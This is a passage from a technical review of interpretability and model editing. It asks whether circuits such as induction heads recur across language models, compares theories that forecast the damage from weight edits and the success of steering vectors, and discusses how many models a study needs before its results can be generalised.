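Any two models with induction heads also share a relation between heads, because an induction head by definition needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports that previous-token heads formed in the first layer and induction heads in the second in all four of its training runs.

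Of the five kinds of correspondence, place in weight space is the hardest to establish. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) studies a simplified transformer whose training can be described by 19 numbers. Three of them grow large and together make an induction head. The induction head still formed when the researchers removed the other 16. An ordinary language model has no such short description, and Trott attributes only the other four kinds of correspondence to induction heads.

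### Trott's experiment

Trott tested timing and position on simpler heads, those that attend to the previous token. He used Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints from throughout training. For each of four sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), Pythia includes nine versions trained on the same data from different random seeds. At 16 checkpoints, he measured the share of each head's attention that went from a token to the one before it, averaged over sentences from ten English stories.

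In all four model sizes, strong previous-token attention appeared at around 1,000 training steps, or about two billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all runs explained 95% of the variation in the strongest head's score. In larger models, the score started rising slightly earlier, rose faster and peaked higher. The average correlation between two runs' curves was 0.99 for models of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes.

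The heads' positions were much less regular. In the 14-million-parameter model, the strongest heads tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. Across model sizes, there was some sign of a peak in the middle layers but little other agreement.

These results are easier to interpret for position than for timing. Any two curves that start near zero and rise once at about the same checkpoint will correlate strongly, and only a few of the 16 checkpoints come after step 1,000, so the onset is known only roughly. All Pythia models also process the same number of tokens per step, which removes one of the main known causes of differences in when induction heads form. Position, by contrast, varied even between runs that differed only in random seed. Trott defined the heads by their attention alone and did not test whether the models' predictions depended on them.

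### Why position matters to an editor

ROME requires the user to choose which layer to edit. If a mechanism sat at the same relative depth in every model, the user could calculate the layer. If only the mechanism's function is shared across models, the user knows that a suitable layer exists but still has to search for it, as Kwon and colleagues did when tracing led them to different layers in Llama, OLMo and Qwen. The choice of layer matters less if an edit only has to work on the prompt used to make it, since ROME passed that test at nearly every layer of GPT-J. It seems to matter more if the edit must also work when the question format changes.

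The largest study of how much position varies between training runs is by Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*. They trained 26 small transformer designs, most of them 50 times from different random seeds. They matched each head to the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of each other run, then averaged the similarities. In an eight-layer model, the average was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. In models with eight or more layers, the least reproducible layer was usually between 40% and 80% of the way through the model.

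When a head could be matched with one in any layer, most heads' best matches were still at a similar depth, though those for middle-layer heads were often in neighbouring layers. Copying a layer number between runs of the same design is therefore roughly right.

Bali and colleagues also found the residual stream much more stable than the heads that write into it. This would favour steering methods that add a vector to the stream over methods that pick out individual heads. The size of the gap is uncertain because they measured heads and the residual stream in different ways. Their study also leaves out the MLPs, which locate-then-edit methods change, and its largest model has only 124 million parameters. They also found that training with AdamW, a common optimizer, made heads in the deeper models more reproducible with almost no loss in performance.

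Training choices can move a mechanism even further than a change of seed. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, a different training curriculum with the same computing budget moved induction heads about three layers earlier in a model with 0.13 billion parameters and two layers earlier in one with 0.5 billion. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) examines a model that its developers enlarged during training by duplicating layers. The enlarged model's twelve strongest induction heads descended from four heads in the original four-layer model, so their positions reflect how the model was built. Another model in the study runs the same eight layers twice, so a weight edit in those layers would act twice on every input. Strong induction heads appeared in both passes.

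Some important attention heads sit in similar positions across models. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) found a few heads that matter for almost every task, usually in the first or second layer, in all the Llama models and two Qwen models it tested. Removing them makes a model repeat itself or give the same answer to every question. An editor could use these heads as a reliable list of places to avoid.

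### The same algorithm with different heads

The best evidence that mechanisms carry over comes from Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They followed four simple tasks through 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. The task they studied most closely is to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The models do it in three stages:

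1. Induction heads and duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has occurred twice.
2. S-inhibition heads use this to direct the next heads away from "John" (S stands for the subject of the sentence).
3. Name-mover heads copy "Mary" to the output, while copy-suppression heads lower the probability of the repeated name.

To check whether a model still worked this way, Tigges and colleagues disabled one link between stages and compared the effect with that of disabling everything that could feed the same stage. The links generally accounted for more than half of the effect, and the name-mover and copy-suppression heads for more than 70%. These figures stayed steady throughout training and were high in models of every size from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

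The heads performing each role changed during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. Late in training, the main successor head, which turns "Thursday" into "Friday", weakened as a head six layers later took over. An edit that targeted either of the original heads at an early checkpoint would have missed the mechanism in the finished model, even though the algorithm was the same.

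All these models come from one family with the same training data and nearly the same design. Tigges and colleagues say they can't tell whether the result holds outside Pythia, or for harder tasks with more possible solutions.

### Two ways to add on a clock face

The best-known counterexample to universality comes from small networks trained on modular addition. This works like adding hours on a clock, where 10 o'clock plus 3 hours is 1 o'clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add with 59 numbers instead of 12. The networks placed each number $a$ on a circle at an angle $\theta_a$. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the networks then used one of two algorithms.

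The Clock algorithm adds the two angles, which requires multiplying the inputs together, and scores each candidate answer $c$ by how close its angle is to the sum:

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos(\theta_a + \theta_b - \theta_c)$$

The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle, and works out which slice it falls in. The score gains an extra factor:

$$Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\tfrac{\theta_a - \theta_b}{2}\right| \cos(\theta_a + \theta_b - \theta_c)$$

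The factor depends on how far apart the two inputs are. On a twelve-hour face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the algorithm gets the same result for both, even though one pair adds up to 8 and the other to 10. Networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders.

Transformers with ordinary attention seemed to learn the Clock, and a version with constant attention learned the Pizza. In the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the outputs from a single circle, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. Changing the networks' width or attention strength switched them sharply from one algorithm to the other. Chughtai and colleagues studied a broader class of such operations. They could describe the whole family of circuits that networks might learn, but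 which of these circuits a given network learned, and in what order, was arbitrary.

Two later studies dispute the counterexample. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that all these networks approximate the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from partial information about it, such as its remainders. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, reply to Zhong and colleagues directly. They model each first-layer neuron as responding to $\cos(\theta_a + \phi) + \cos(\theta_b + \phi')$, where the offsets $\phi$ and $\phi'$ are learned. If the two offsets are equal, this expands to

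$$(\cos\theta_a + \cos\theta_b)\cos\phi - (\sin\theta_a + \sin\theta_b)\sin\phi$$

When the offsets match, the neuron depends on the inputs only through the sum of their two positions, which is twice the Pizza's midpoint. The offsets nearly always matched across hundreds of trained networks, whether the networks used ordinary or constant attention. A Clock network that Zhong and colleagues published showed the same disc-shaped pattern as their Pizza network. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock, as originally described, does not arise in practice.

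The matter isn't fully settled, since *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still describes the standard network as using the Clock. Two networks that share a disc in the first layer can also respond differently to the same edit. When Zhong and colleagues kept only three circles from each network's input vectors, the Clock network still got every sum right, but the Pizza network's accuracy fell to 91.4%. That difference matters for editing whether or not the two networks count as using the same algorithm.

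### Language models from different families

Studies in 2026 tested whether the name-completion circuit recurs outside Pythia. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) compared Pythia 1B with OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with a similar number of active parameters. For each model, Xu selected heads by their attention patterns, removed them as a group and measured the change in accuracy. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

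| Heads removed | Pythia 1B (90.4% before) | OLMo 1B (87.8%) | OLMoE (58.6%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name-mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

Each model depended most on a different type of head. Xu repeated the comparison on three other tasks and reports that no two of the 12 combinations of model and task shared both the most important type of head and a similar effect size. This criterion makes it easy to call mechanisms different, because effect sizes almost always differ. For example, on a task that asks which of two people lives in which city, OLMo and OLMoE both relied most on previous-token heads, with losses of 32 and 38 points.

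The Pythia column also seems to contradict Tigges and colleagues, who found that name movers do the final step in Pythia models. Much of the disagreement probably comes from how each study chose heads. Tigges and colleagues counted only heads whose removal hurt performance, whereas Xu took the heads with the strongest attention pattern. When Xu removed Pythia's name-mover and S-inhibition heads together, accuracy fell to 37.6% and the model began to favor the wrong name, so the late part of the circuit does exist there. Xu also reports that GPT-2 small can't do the task, although researchers first mapped the circuit in that model, which suggests that something in the prompts or set-up differs from earlier work.

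*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compares Pythia with Qwen2.5. Breaking the models' ability to continue repeated sequences required removing 22 and 28 attention heads in the two larger Pythia models, but only two to six in the Qwen models. Venkatesh attributes this difference to Qwen's design, in which groups of heads share one set of key and value matrices, so removing one set disables the whole group. But the two families also differ in training data, and Venkatesh acknowledges that the comparison can't separate the causes.

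The more striking claim is that a single first-layer head carries both name completion and factual recall in the two larger Qwen models. This is doubtful because, although removing the head ruins these two unrelated tasks, it may be one of the general-purpose early heads that every task needs. The controls removed heads in other layers, so they can't rule this out.

Circuits that look different can also compute the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits' connections differed, even between repeated extractions under identical conditions. But a circuit found with rare words also worked on common ones, and in every model except the smallest, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The extraction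 method seems to pick one of many equivalent sets of connections. The differences between profiles in Xu's table are harder to explain this way, because each profile shows how removing heads affected the whole model.

One model may use several mechanisms for what a researcher calls one task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that a circuit extracted from one variant of a task often failed to explain the model's behaviour on another variant. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared the circuits that a model uses for different tasks and found that they shared mostly MLPs, while most attention heads were not shared. Two circuits that overlap heavily in their MLPs may therefore serve quite different tasks. The size of the shared part also depended on the method used to find the circuits.

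### What an editor could predict

If two models correspond in function, an editor can expect to find something to edit in the second and can choose a method that suits that type of component. Trott considers functional correspondence the only kind strictly necessary for calling two circuits the same. The editor still has to find the site. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026), for example, tries to shorten the search by learning which parts of one model play the role of a known circuit in another.

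If a mechanism sits at the same position in two models, an editor who has found it in one can skip the search in the other, or at least narrow it to a few layers. The evidence supports narrowing the search between retrained copies of one design, but the evidence is much weaker between model families.

Knowing when a mechanism emerges helps an editor decide how early in training to try an edit. For example, a Pythia model has no strong previous-token heads to edit at 500 steps. But an edit made after the mechanism emerges may not survive further training, since heads can change roles long after a circuit has formed.

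The relations between a model's components predict the side effects of an edit. For example, disabling previous-token heads should also disable the induction heads that read from them, in any model where that link holds. Xu's results show that a task can depend heavily on such a link. Removing eight previous-token heads from OLMoE cut its accuracy at continuing sequences such as days and months by 58 points, far more than removing the heads that seemed specialised for the task. In Pythia and OLMo, removing previous-token heads barely affected performance at comparing years.

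A match in weight space would allow the most transfer, because an editor could reuse the first model's weight change in the second instead of computing a new one. But the two models' weights would first have to be expressed in the same coordinates, and the maps used to move steering vectors between models don't align the neurons inside the MLPs.

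## Which theories predict whether an edit will work?

A theory that predicts an edit's outcome before anyone tries it could help someone editing a model, even if nobody knows whether two models share a mechanism. Ideally, it would predict which models, layers and inputs the edit will work on, and what else the edit will damage. Causal tracing was an early candidate, but its results predict almost nothing about whether an edit will succeed. Researchers have since proposed theories to predict the damage from weight edits or the success of steering.

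### Damage along quiet directions

A layer's activations vary much more along some directions than others. Ren and colleagues argue that weight edits are most disruptive along the directions where activations vary least, because even a small change can be larger than anything the layer normally produces in those directions.

To measure this, they run the model on $n$ texts, record an MLP's output for each one and subtract the average. A singular value decomposition then gives a set of directions $u_k$ at right angles to one another, each with a singular value $\sigma_k$. The square of $\sigma_k$ is the sum, over all the texts, of the squared activation along $u_k$. The typical size of the activation along that direction (its root mean square) is therefore $\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}$. If an edit changes the MLP's output by $\Delta h$, the part of the change along $u_k$ is $c_k = u_k^{\top}\Delta h$.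 Dividing this by the typical size gives the relative change:

$$R_k = \frac{|c_k|}{\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}$$

Suppose $n$ is 10,000 and an edit shifts the output by 0.05 along each of two directions. If the first has $\sigma = 500$, its activations typically measure 5, so $R$ is 0.01 and the edit hardly matters. If the second has $\sigma = 2$, its activations typically measure 0.02, so $R$ is 2.5. In the worst case, every later edit pushes the same way, and $R$ after $T$ edits is $T$ times as large as after one. The first direction would then take 100 edits to reach $R = 1$, which the second exceeds after one edit.

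The theory rests on three assumptions. One is that activations have very small singular values in some directions, which Ren and colleagues call dimensional collapse. They tested this on 100,000 web texts. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the effective rank (roughly, the number of directions in real use) was 76 to 80% of the maximum at the layers they sampled up to layer 25, then fell to 50% at layer 30 and 25% at layer 31. The collapse is mild in the early layers, where locate-then-edit methods usually make their changes. At layer 5, the largest singular value was 57 million times the smallest. 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so if they used it, the smallest values may be rounding error.

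They also assume that a single edit changes the activations so little that the MLP's nonlinear function is approximately linear over that change. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit don't need this assumption at the layer they edit, because they change the down-projection, which comes after the nonlinear function. The supporting measurements look faulty, though. In Llama 3.1, all three methods changed the outputs of layers 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 by the same average amounts, to two decimal places. The methods compute different updates, so these amounts should differ, and the figures probably include something besides the effect of the edits.

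The last assumption is that the directions stay roughly the same as edits accumulate. Ren and colleagues found that the loud directions were fairly stable early in a series of edits, but the quiet ones, which matter most to the theory, drifted quickly. They argue that this drift makes the real damage worse than the formula predicts. That is plausible, but it means the formula can't tell us how bad the damage will be.

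Even a correct value of $R$ would not show that an edit causes harm. Ren and colleagues concede that quiet directions need not be meaningful, and that edits need not concentrate their changes in those directions. If no later layer uses a direction, a change along it of 2.5 times the usual size has no effect. Ren and colleagues also measured the output of one MLP at a time, but other layers may write a lot into the residual stream along a direction that is quiet in that MLP, and the next layer reads the total.

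The best test of the theory is whether $R$ predicts behaviour. Ren and colleagues took the median $R$ in each edited layer at successive points in a series of edits, averaged these medians over layers, and compared the average with the model's scores. The table gives rank correlations, where −1 means that a score falls whenever $R$ rises. WISE is an editor that stores new facts in extra parameters.

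| | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New answers on the editing prompts | −0.86 | −0.96 | −0.77 | −0.20 |
| New answers on rewordings | −0.86 | −0.42 | −0.08 | 0.64 |
| Unrelated answers unchanged | −0.91 | −0.73 | −0.49 | 0.03 |
| Portability | −0.86 | −0.81 | −0.66 | 0.35 |

All four correlations are statistically significant for ROME, three are for MEMIT, one is for WISE, and none is for AlphaEdit. AlphaEdit's scores were fairly stable, so there was little decline to predict. Judging by the p-values, each method has only nine data points. Both $R$ and the damage tend to grow as edits accumulate, so the number of edits might predict the scores just as well.

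An editor can calculate $R$ before testing or releasing the edited model, but only after computing the weight change. $R$ may therefore serve as a warning sign, but it can't be used to forecast an edit's success from the model alone. Ren and colleagues describe the theory as a falsifiable hypothesis.

The experiments are more persuasive than the theory. The edited models wrote freely and another model judged their answers, which is a harder test than comparing two probabilities. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, after a full series of zsRE edits, AlphaEdit scored 69% on the editing prompts and 56% on rewordings, but only 9% on portability. In a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, edits could produce the right next word, but the model's written reasoning often returned to the old fact.

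SCR, a text-store method developed by three of the study's five authors, retrieves the relevant new facts and puts them in the prompt. In the reasoning model, the four scores averaged 60 after a series of edits with SCR, 24 with AlphaEdit, and below 4 with every other method that changes or adds parameters. SCR beat all the parameter edits on simple facts, and led in "nearly all settings" when the edits described whole events, but it makes answers slower. Because retrieval doesn't change the weights, its success is consistent with the theory of quiet directions, but also with any other explanation of why weight edits do damage.

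### Representation shattering

Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, look for the cause of the damage in the content of the edit. They trained a two-layer transformer on facts about 2,048 invented entities, which were arranged in three rings, in a different order in each. Each fact specifies which entity is one to four steps clockwise or anticlockwise from another. The model recalled 94 to 99% of the facts and could infer others that were not in its training text. Its activations for the entities also formed a ring.

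To measure how much an edit disturbs this arrangement, they calculated the distance between every pair of entities' activation vectors, put the distances in a matrix $D$, and compared the matrices before and after:

$$\text{distortion} = \frac{\|D_{\text{after}} - D_{\text{before}}\|}{\|D_{\text{before}}\|}$$

If three entities are all a distance of 1 apart, and an edit moves one of them to a distance of 2 from the others, the distortion is 0.82.

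They then used ROME to insert false facts whose answers were one to four steps around the ring from the true ones. The table shows the average effect on facts the editor was trying to preserve.

| Steps from the old answer to the new one | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in recall (percentage points) | −1.9 | −66.7 | −75.5 | −75.4 |
| Distortion | 1.8 | 20.8 | 25.3 | 27.3 |

Edits that corrected the model's own mistakes also lowered recall, by about 22 points on average. Among these edits, the distortion explained 90% of the variation in lost accuracy ($r^2 = 0.905$). An editor can measure distortion only after the edit but knows the number of steps in advance, and so can use this theory to make a forecast.

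Nishi and colleagues also tested the forecast on models they had not built. Llama 3 8B Instruct represents the months as a ring. They used MEMIT to change the answers to prompts such as "January is followed eight months later by the month of", replacing September with August, July or June. The further the new month was from the right one, the more the ring deformed and the lower the model scored on a general reasoning exam. Results for Mamba were similar. The trend carried over to these models, but the size of the damage did not. The small transformer collapsed between one step and two, while Llama declined gradually.

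Most facts aren't arranged in a ring, and it isn't obvious whether Rome is further from Paris than Berlin is. An editor could measure the distance between two cities in the model's own activations, but that would extend the theory and need its own test. Nishi and colleagues did go beyond rings in preliminary experiments on countries and their cities.

### Agreement among the training examples

A mean-difference vector is an average, which is a poor summary if the examples differ widely. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how well the examples agree. For each question, they subtracted the activation for the non-matching answer from the activation for the matching one, and took the cosine between this difference $d_i$ and the steering vector $v$:

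$$\cos(d_i, v) = \frac{d_i \cdot v}{\|d_i\|\,\|v\|}$$

The differences $(2,1)$ and $(2,-1)$ average to $(2,0)$, and each has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with that average. The differences $(1,3)$ and $(1,-3)$ average to $(1,0)$, but each has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with it, so the average represents neither example well. They also measured how cleanly the matching and non-matching activations separate along $v$.

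Braun and colleagues tested only Llama 2 7B Chat, using 36 sets of questions about behaviours. On average, steering pushed about a third of the answers the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% across behaviours. Steering had larger effects and pushed fewer answers the wrong way for behaviours with higher agreement and cleaner separation. This finding comes from comparing behaviours ranked by how well they steer, including the six best and the six worst. Braun and colleagues say other models still need testing.

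An editor can compute both measures before steering, but neither indicates which layer to use or what steering will damage. The study of 50 behaviours also casts doubt on whether separation predicts success. In his thesis on the same experiments, Braun attributes the failures to behaviours that a single straight direction can't approximate well.

### Reading the answer from an intermediate layer

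*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) uses the logit lens to predict which concepts can be steered and at which layer. Its measure, $A_{\text{lin}}$, is the share of prompts for which the lens ranks the correct answer first at a given layer. Computing it takes no training and only one run of the model per prompt.

It should work because the model's output step, $C$, is roughly linear. Adding a steering vector $d$ to an activation $h$ gives

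$$C(h + d) \approx C(h) + C(d)$$

so the vector raises the target word only if $C(d)$ gives that word a high score. In Gemma 2 2B, Billa steered prompts about London towards "Paris". At layer 22, the model placed Big Ben in "the heart of Paris, France". At layer 13, the middle of the network, the lens accuracy was zero and steering left the text unchanged.

The main test used 24 pairs of single-word answers, such as Europe and Asia or hot and cold. Across these pairs, the rank correlation between the highest lens accuracy at any layer and the largest steering effect was between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models. Billa recommends steering if the highest accuracy is above 0.1 and not steering if it is below 0.05. These thresholds come from Pythia 2.8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, and also held for Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Lens accuracy in the smallest Qwen model predicted which concepts could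 be steered in Llama 3.1 8B, with a correlation of 0.85, so an editor could screen concepts on a small model with less compute.

Part of the correlation comes from concepts for which both the lens and steering fail completely. Among concepts above the 0.1 threshold, the correlation was only 0.50 in Pythia and 0.52 in Gemma, though it stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three models. Lens accuracy also mispredicts some individual concepts. For odd and even numbers, it reached 0.27 in Gemma, but steering had almost no effect because $C(d)$ ranked "odd" behind more than 13,000 other tokens.

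Forecasts of the best layer to edit add less. In Gemma 2 2B, the layer with the highest lens accuracy was the best or nearly the best place to steer on four of the five tasks. On the fifth, geography, it was the last layer, where steering had 0.1% of the best possible effect. Excluding the last layer fixed this, but always steering at the second-last layer did equally well on three tasks and achieved 92% and 79% of the best effect on the other two. Hase and colleagues also found that a fixed choice of layer was hard to beat for weight edits.

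These results are for one-word answers. In the four transformers Billa compared, lens accuracy stayed at zero through the first 70 to 80% of the layers. Panickssery and colleagues steered sycophancy best at about layer 13 of 32, so an editor following Billa's rule would probably choose a layer far too late for such behaviours.

Billa also measured side effects as the change in the model's predictions on 50 unrelated prompts. In Gemma, the length of the steering vector had a 0.96 correlation with these side effects. An editor knows the length before steering, so it is the simplest predictor of side effects among these theories.

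### Forecasting a single attempt

Whether steering works also depends on the prompt and the steering strength. For *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 1.4 million steered responses from Qwen3 1.7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The responses covered 150 concepts, from using emojis to answering like a lawyer, at many strengths. A judge model labelled each response as too weakly steered, successful, or so strongly steered that it no longer answered the prompt. With mean-difference vectors, only 16 to 22% of attempts succeeded.

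SteerBoost uses the first few tokens of a steered response to predict which of the three labels the full response will get. It runs the unsteered model on the same tokens and compares the steered and unsteered activations at several layers. One feature is the cosine between the steering vector and the change it has caused in a later layer. An ensemble of decision trees makes the prediction from these features.

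Fan and colleagues scored the predictions by macro-F1, which averages accuracy over the three labels so that common ones don't dominate. Random guessing would score about 0.3. For mean-difference vectors, SteerBoost scored about 0.80 on new prompts for concepts it had trained on, and 0.69 to 0.72 on 30 new concepts. Its most common mistake was labeling a successful attempt as too weak. Fan and colleagues did not test it on a model left out of its training.

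This forecast strictly comes too late, because steering has already started. A version that used only the vector's length and the steering strength could make its forecast beforehand, but it scored 0.68 to 0.78 on familiar concepts and only 0.52 to 0.64 on new ones. The predictions carry over to new concepts because of the activations from the early tokens. SteerBoost is still useful for choosing a strength. Trying up to 20 of its highest-ranked strengths recovered about 98% of the successes found by trying all 45, while generating about 11% as much text.

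### Answers the model already favours

*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (Yu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) proposes that vectors for correctness, safety or bias mostly track how probable the model already finds an answer, and don't represent those concepts at all. The paper defines an answer's basin as the set of all continuations that express that answer, and the basin's mass, $m(a)$, as their total probability.

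The hypothesis starts from how researchers build the vectors. They subtract activations for wrong answers from activations for right ones. A good model usually gives the right answer more probability, so the same subtraction also separates likely answers from unlikely ones. If $m'(a)$ is the mass after steering, the prediction is that

$$\log\frac{m'(a)}{m(a)} > \log\frac{m'(b)}{m(b)} \quad\text{whenever}\quad m(a) > m(b)$$

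Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to the right answer and 0.4 to the wrong one. Steering for correctness might change these to 0.7 and 0.3. On another question, where the model starts with 0.4 for the right answer and 0.6 for the wrong one, the same steering vector would make the wrong answer even more likely, so it would fail on the questions the model already gets wrong, where an editor most needs it.

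The evidence from probes is strong. Yu and colleagues trained some correctness probes on questions where the model favoured the right answer and others on questions where it favoured a wrong one, labelling answers the same way in both cases. In all 12 combinations of four Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models with three datasets, the probes trained where the model favoured the right answer beat a simple baseline, while the others did worse than it. They also trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, to prefer the more probable one. In Qwen2.5 7B, these probes picked the right answer to 78% of questions from a science exam, compared with 50% for the baseline, although their training included no right answers.

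The steering prediction has much less support. Yu and colleagues tested it on one model, Gemma 3 4B, with questions about social bias and safety. A fixed vector raised an answer more, whether right or wrong, when the model already favoured it. They show this as curves and don't report how often the rule correctly predicts the outcome for a single question.

The hypothesis can't hold for steering in general. The vectors that made Gemma 2 answer English prompts in German made a kind of answer more likely that had almost no probability before, and so did Billa's vector for Paris. The hypothesis could still explain some of the answers that steering pushes the wrong way. An editor can test it in advance by sampling a model's answers to a question before steering.

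### Where the predictions differ

| | When the forecast is available | What it predicts | Result | Tested on a model not used to build it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative change $R$ (Ren and colleagues) | After computing the edit | Damage as edits accumulate | Correlations of about −0.9 for ROME, none significant for AlphaEdit | Quiet directions appear in several models |
| Distance from old answer to new (Nishi and colleagues) | Before the edit | Damage to other knowledge | Damage grows with distance | Yes, the trend held in Llama 3 and Mamba |
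| Agreement among examples (Braun and colleagues) | Before steering | Which behaviours steer | Higher for behaviours that steer well | No |
| Lens accuracy (Billa) | Before steering | Which concepts steer, and at which layer | Correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 for concepts | Yes, thresholds held in two more models |
| Early tokens (Fan and colleagues) | After a few steered tokens | Whether one attempt succeeds | Macro-F1 of 0.69 to 0.72 on new concepts | No |
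| Existing preferences (Yu and colleagues) | Before steering | Which questions a correctness vector helps | Effect reversed as predicted on two datasets | No, for steering |

Most of these forecasts compare facts, concepts or prompts within one model, rather than predicting which models a method will fail on. Billa comes closest, but the correlation between models only compares their rankings of concepts, as Tan and colleagues' did. The known failures would make a good test. If quiet directions are why AlphaEdit failed on Gemma 2, the same editor should cause a much larger $R$ in Gemma 2 than in OLMo 2, where MEMIT worked. Similarly, one vector made Gemma 3 12B, but not Gemma 3 4B, mention its hints, so lens accuracy or agreement among examples ought to have been higher for that vector in the 12B model.

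The two accounts of weight-edit damage may partly agree, because moving a fact further probably takes a larger change to the activations, which also raises $R$. An experimenter could separate them by comparing edits that move a fact by different distances but cause equally large changes along the quiet directions. Nishi and colleagues would expect the longer move to do more harm, while $R$ would be the same for both edits.

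Billa's measure and the answer-basin hypothesis imply different outcomes for questions that a model gets wrong. On such questions in Gemma 2 2B, the lens found the right answer at most 17% of the time, which suggests that a vector towards it would have little effect. Yu and colleagues instead predict that a correctness vector would make the wrong answer more likely. The difference matters for fixing a model's mistakes, because if Yu and colleagues are right, the edit would make the model worse.

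## How can we check that a result holds beyond the models tested?

Many studies of editing methods use only two or three models. A method that fails on half of all models would still succeed on all of three randomly chosen models one time in eight, so three successes out of three are weaker evidence than they may seem. Checking that a result holds more broadly takes more models, chosen with some care, and tests that a bad edit would fail.

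### What a run of successes shows

Suppose a method works on a share $p$ of all models, and a researcher picks $n$ of them at random. The chance that it works on every one is $p^n$. The usual 95% lower bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 3 successes out of 3, the bound is 37%, so the result can't rule out that the method fails on most models. The bound rises to 74% for 10 out of 10 and 92% for 36 out of 36. A single failure in 10 lowers it from 74% to 61%.

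Here $n$ is the number of models, not the number of edits. A score of 99% on 2,000 facts is accurate to about half a percentage point for the model tested, but it is still only one observation about models in general. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) recounts a similar mistake that psychologists who study language once made with words. In a thought experiment from the 1960s, two experimenters each pick a random set of nouns and verbs and measure how well people do some task with them, in order to draw conclusions about all English nouns and verbs. If their statistics treat the chosen words as the only ones that exist, a significant result may disappear with a different set of words. Editing papers tend to average over thousands of facts and then treat their two or three models as if they were the only ones.

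### Models are not independent draws

The formula also assumes that the models are drawn independently. Models in one family share a developer, a tokenizer, most of their design and much of their training text, so a method that works on Llama 3 8B will probably work on Llama 3.2 3B, as AlphaEdit did. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) points out that even individual language models are not independent of one another. Dream-7B, for example, started from Qwen2.5's weights.

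Survey statisticians have a rough correction for samples that come in clusters. If $n$ models come in families of $m$, and outcomes within a family have correlation $\rho$, the sample is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent models. Take twelve models from three families of four, with an invented $\rho$ of 0.8. They count as about 3.5 models, and twelve successes then give a lower bound of roughly 43% instead of 78%. The 36 models on which Da Silva and colleagues tested function vectors came from 14 families. If models in a family always agreed, even a perfect record there would have given a bound of 81%, not 92%.

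Counting pairs of models can inflate a sample even more. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) tests whether three interpretability tools transfer across 110 pairs of models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Eleven models are enough to make 110 ordered pairs. The study's five random seeds and specificity controls help show that an effect is more than noise, but they don't increase the number of models tested.

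### Which models a study can speak for

A sample also needs a defined population. Trott defines his as different random seeds of four sizes of Pythia, which he calls arguably the simplest possible population. Few editing papers define one, and readers will naturally assume it is language models in general. Outside researchers can claim to sample only from models with downloadable weights, since the strongest models are closed.

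That group now includes very large models. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K2, with one trillion parameters, in July 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi-K2 is the next open-weight AI milestone from China after Deepseek*. In November 2026 it released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has about 2.8 trillion parameters. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives its score on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0 as 65.7%, against 66.4% for Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5. So researchers can now get the weights of a model close to the frontier, but they are hard to use. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights take up about 2.8 terabytes. Both Kimi models are also mixtures of experts, a design on which researchers have rarely tried editing. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) edited a model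 with 72 billion parameters and described that size as an order of magnitude beyond mainstream practice.

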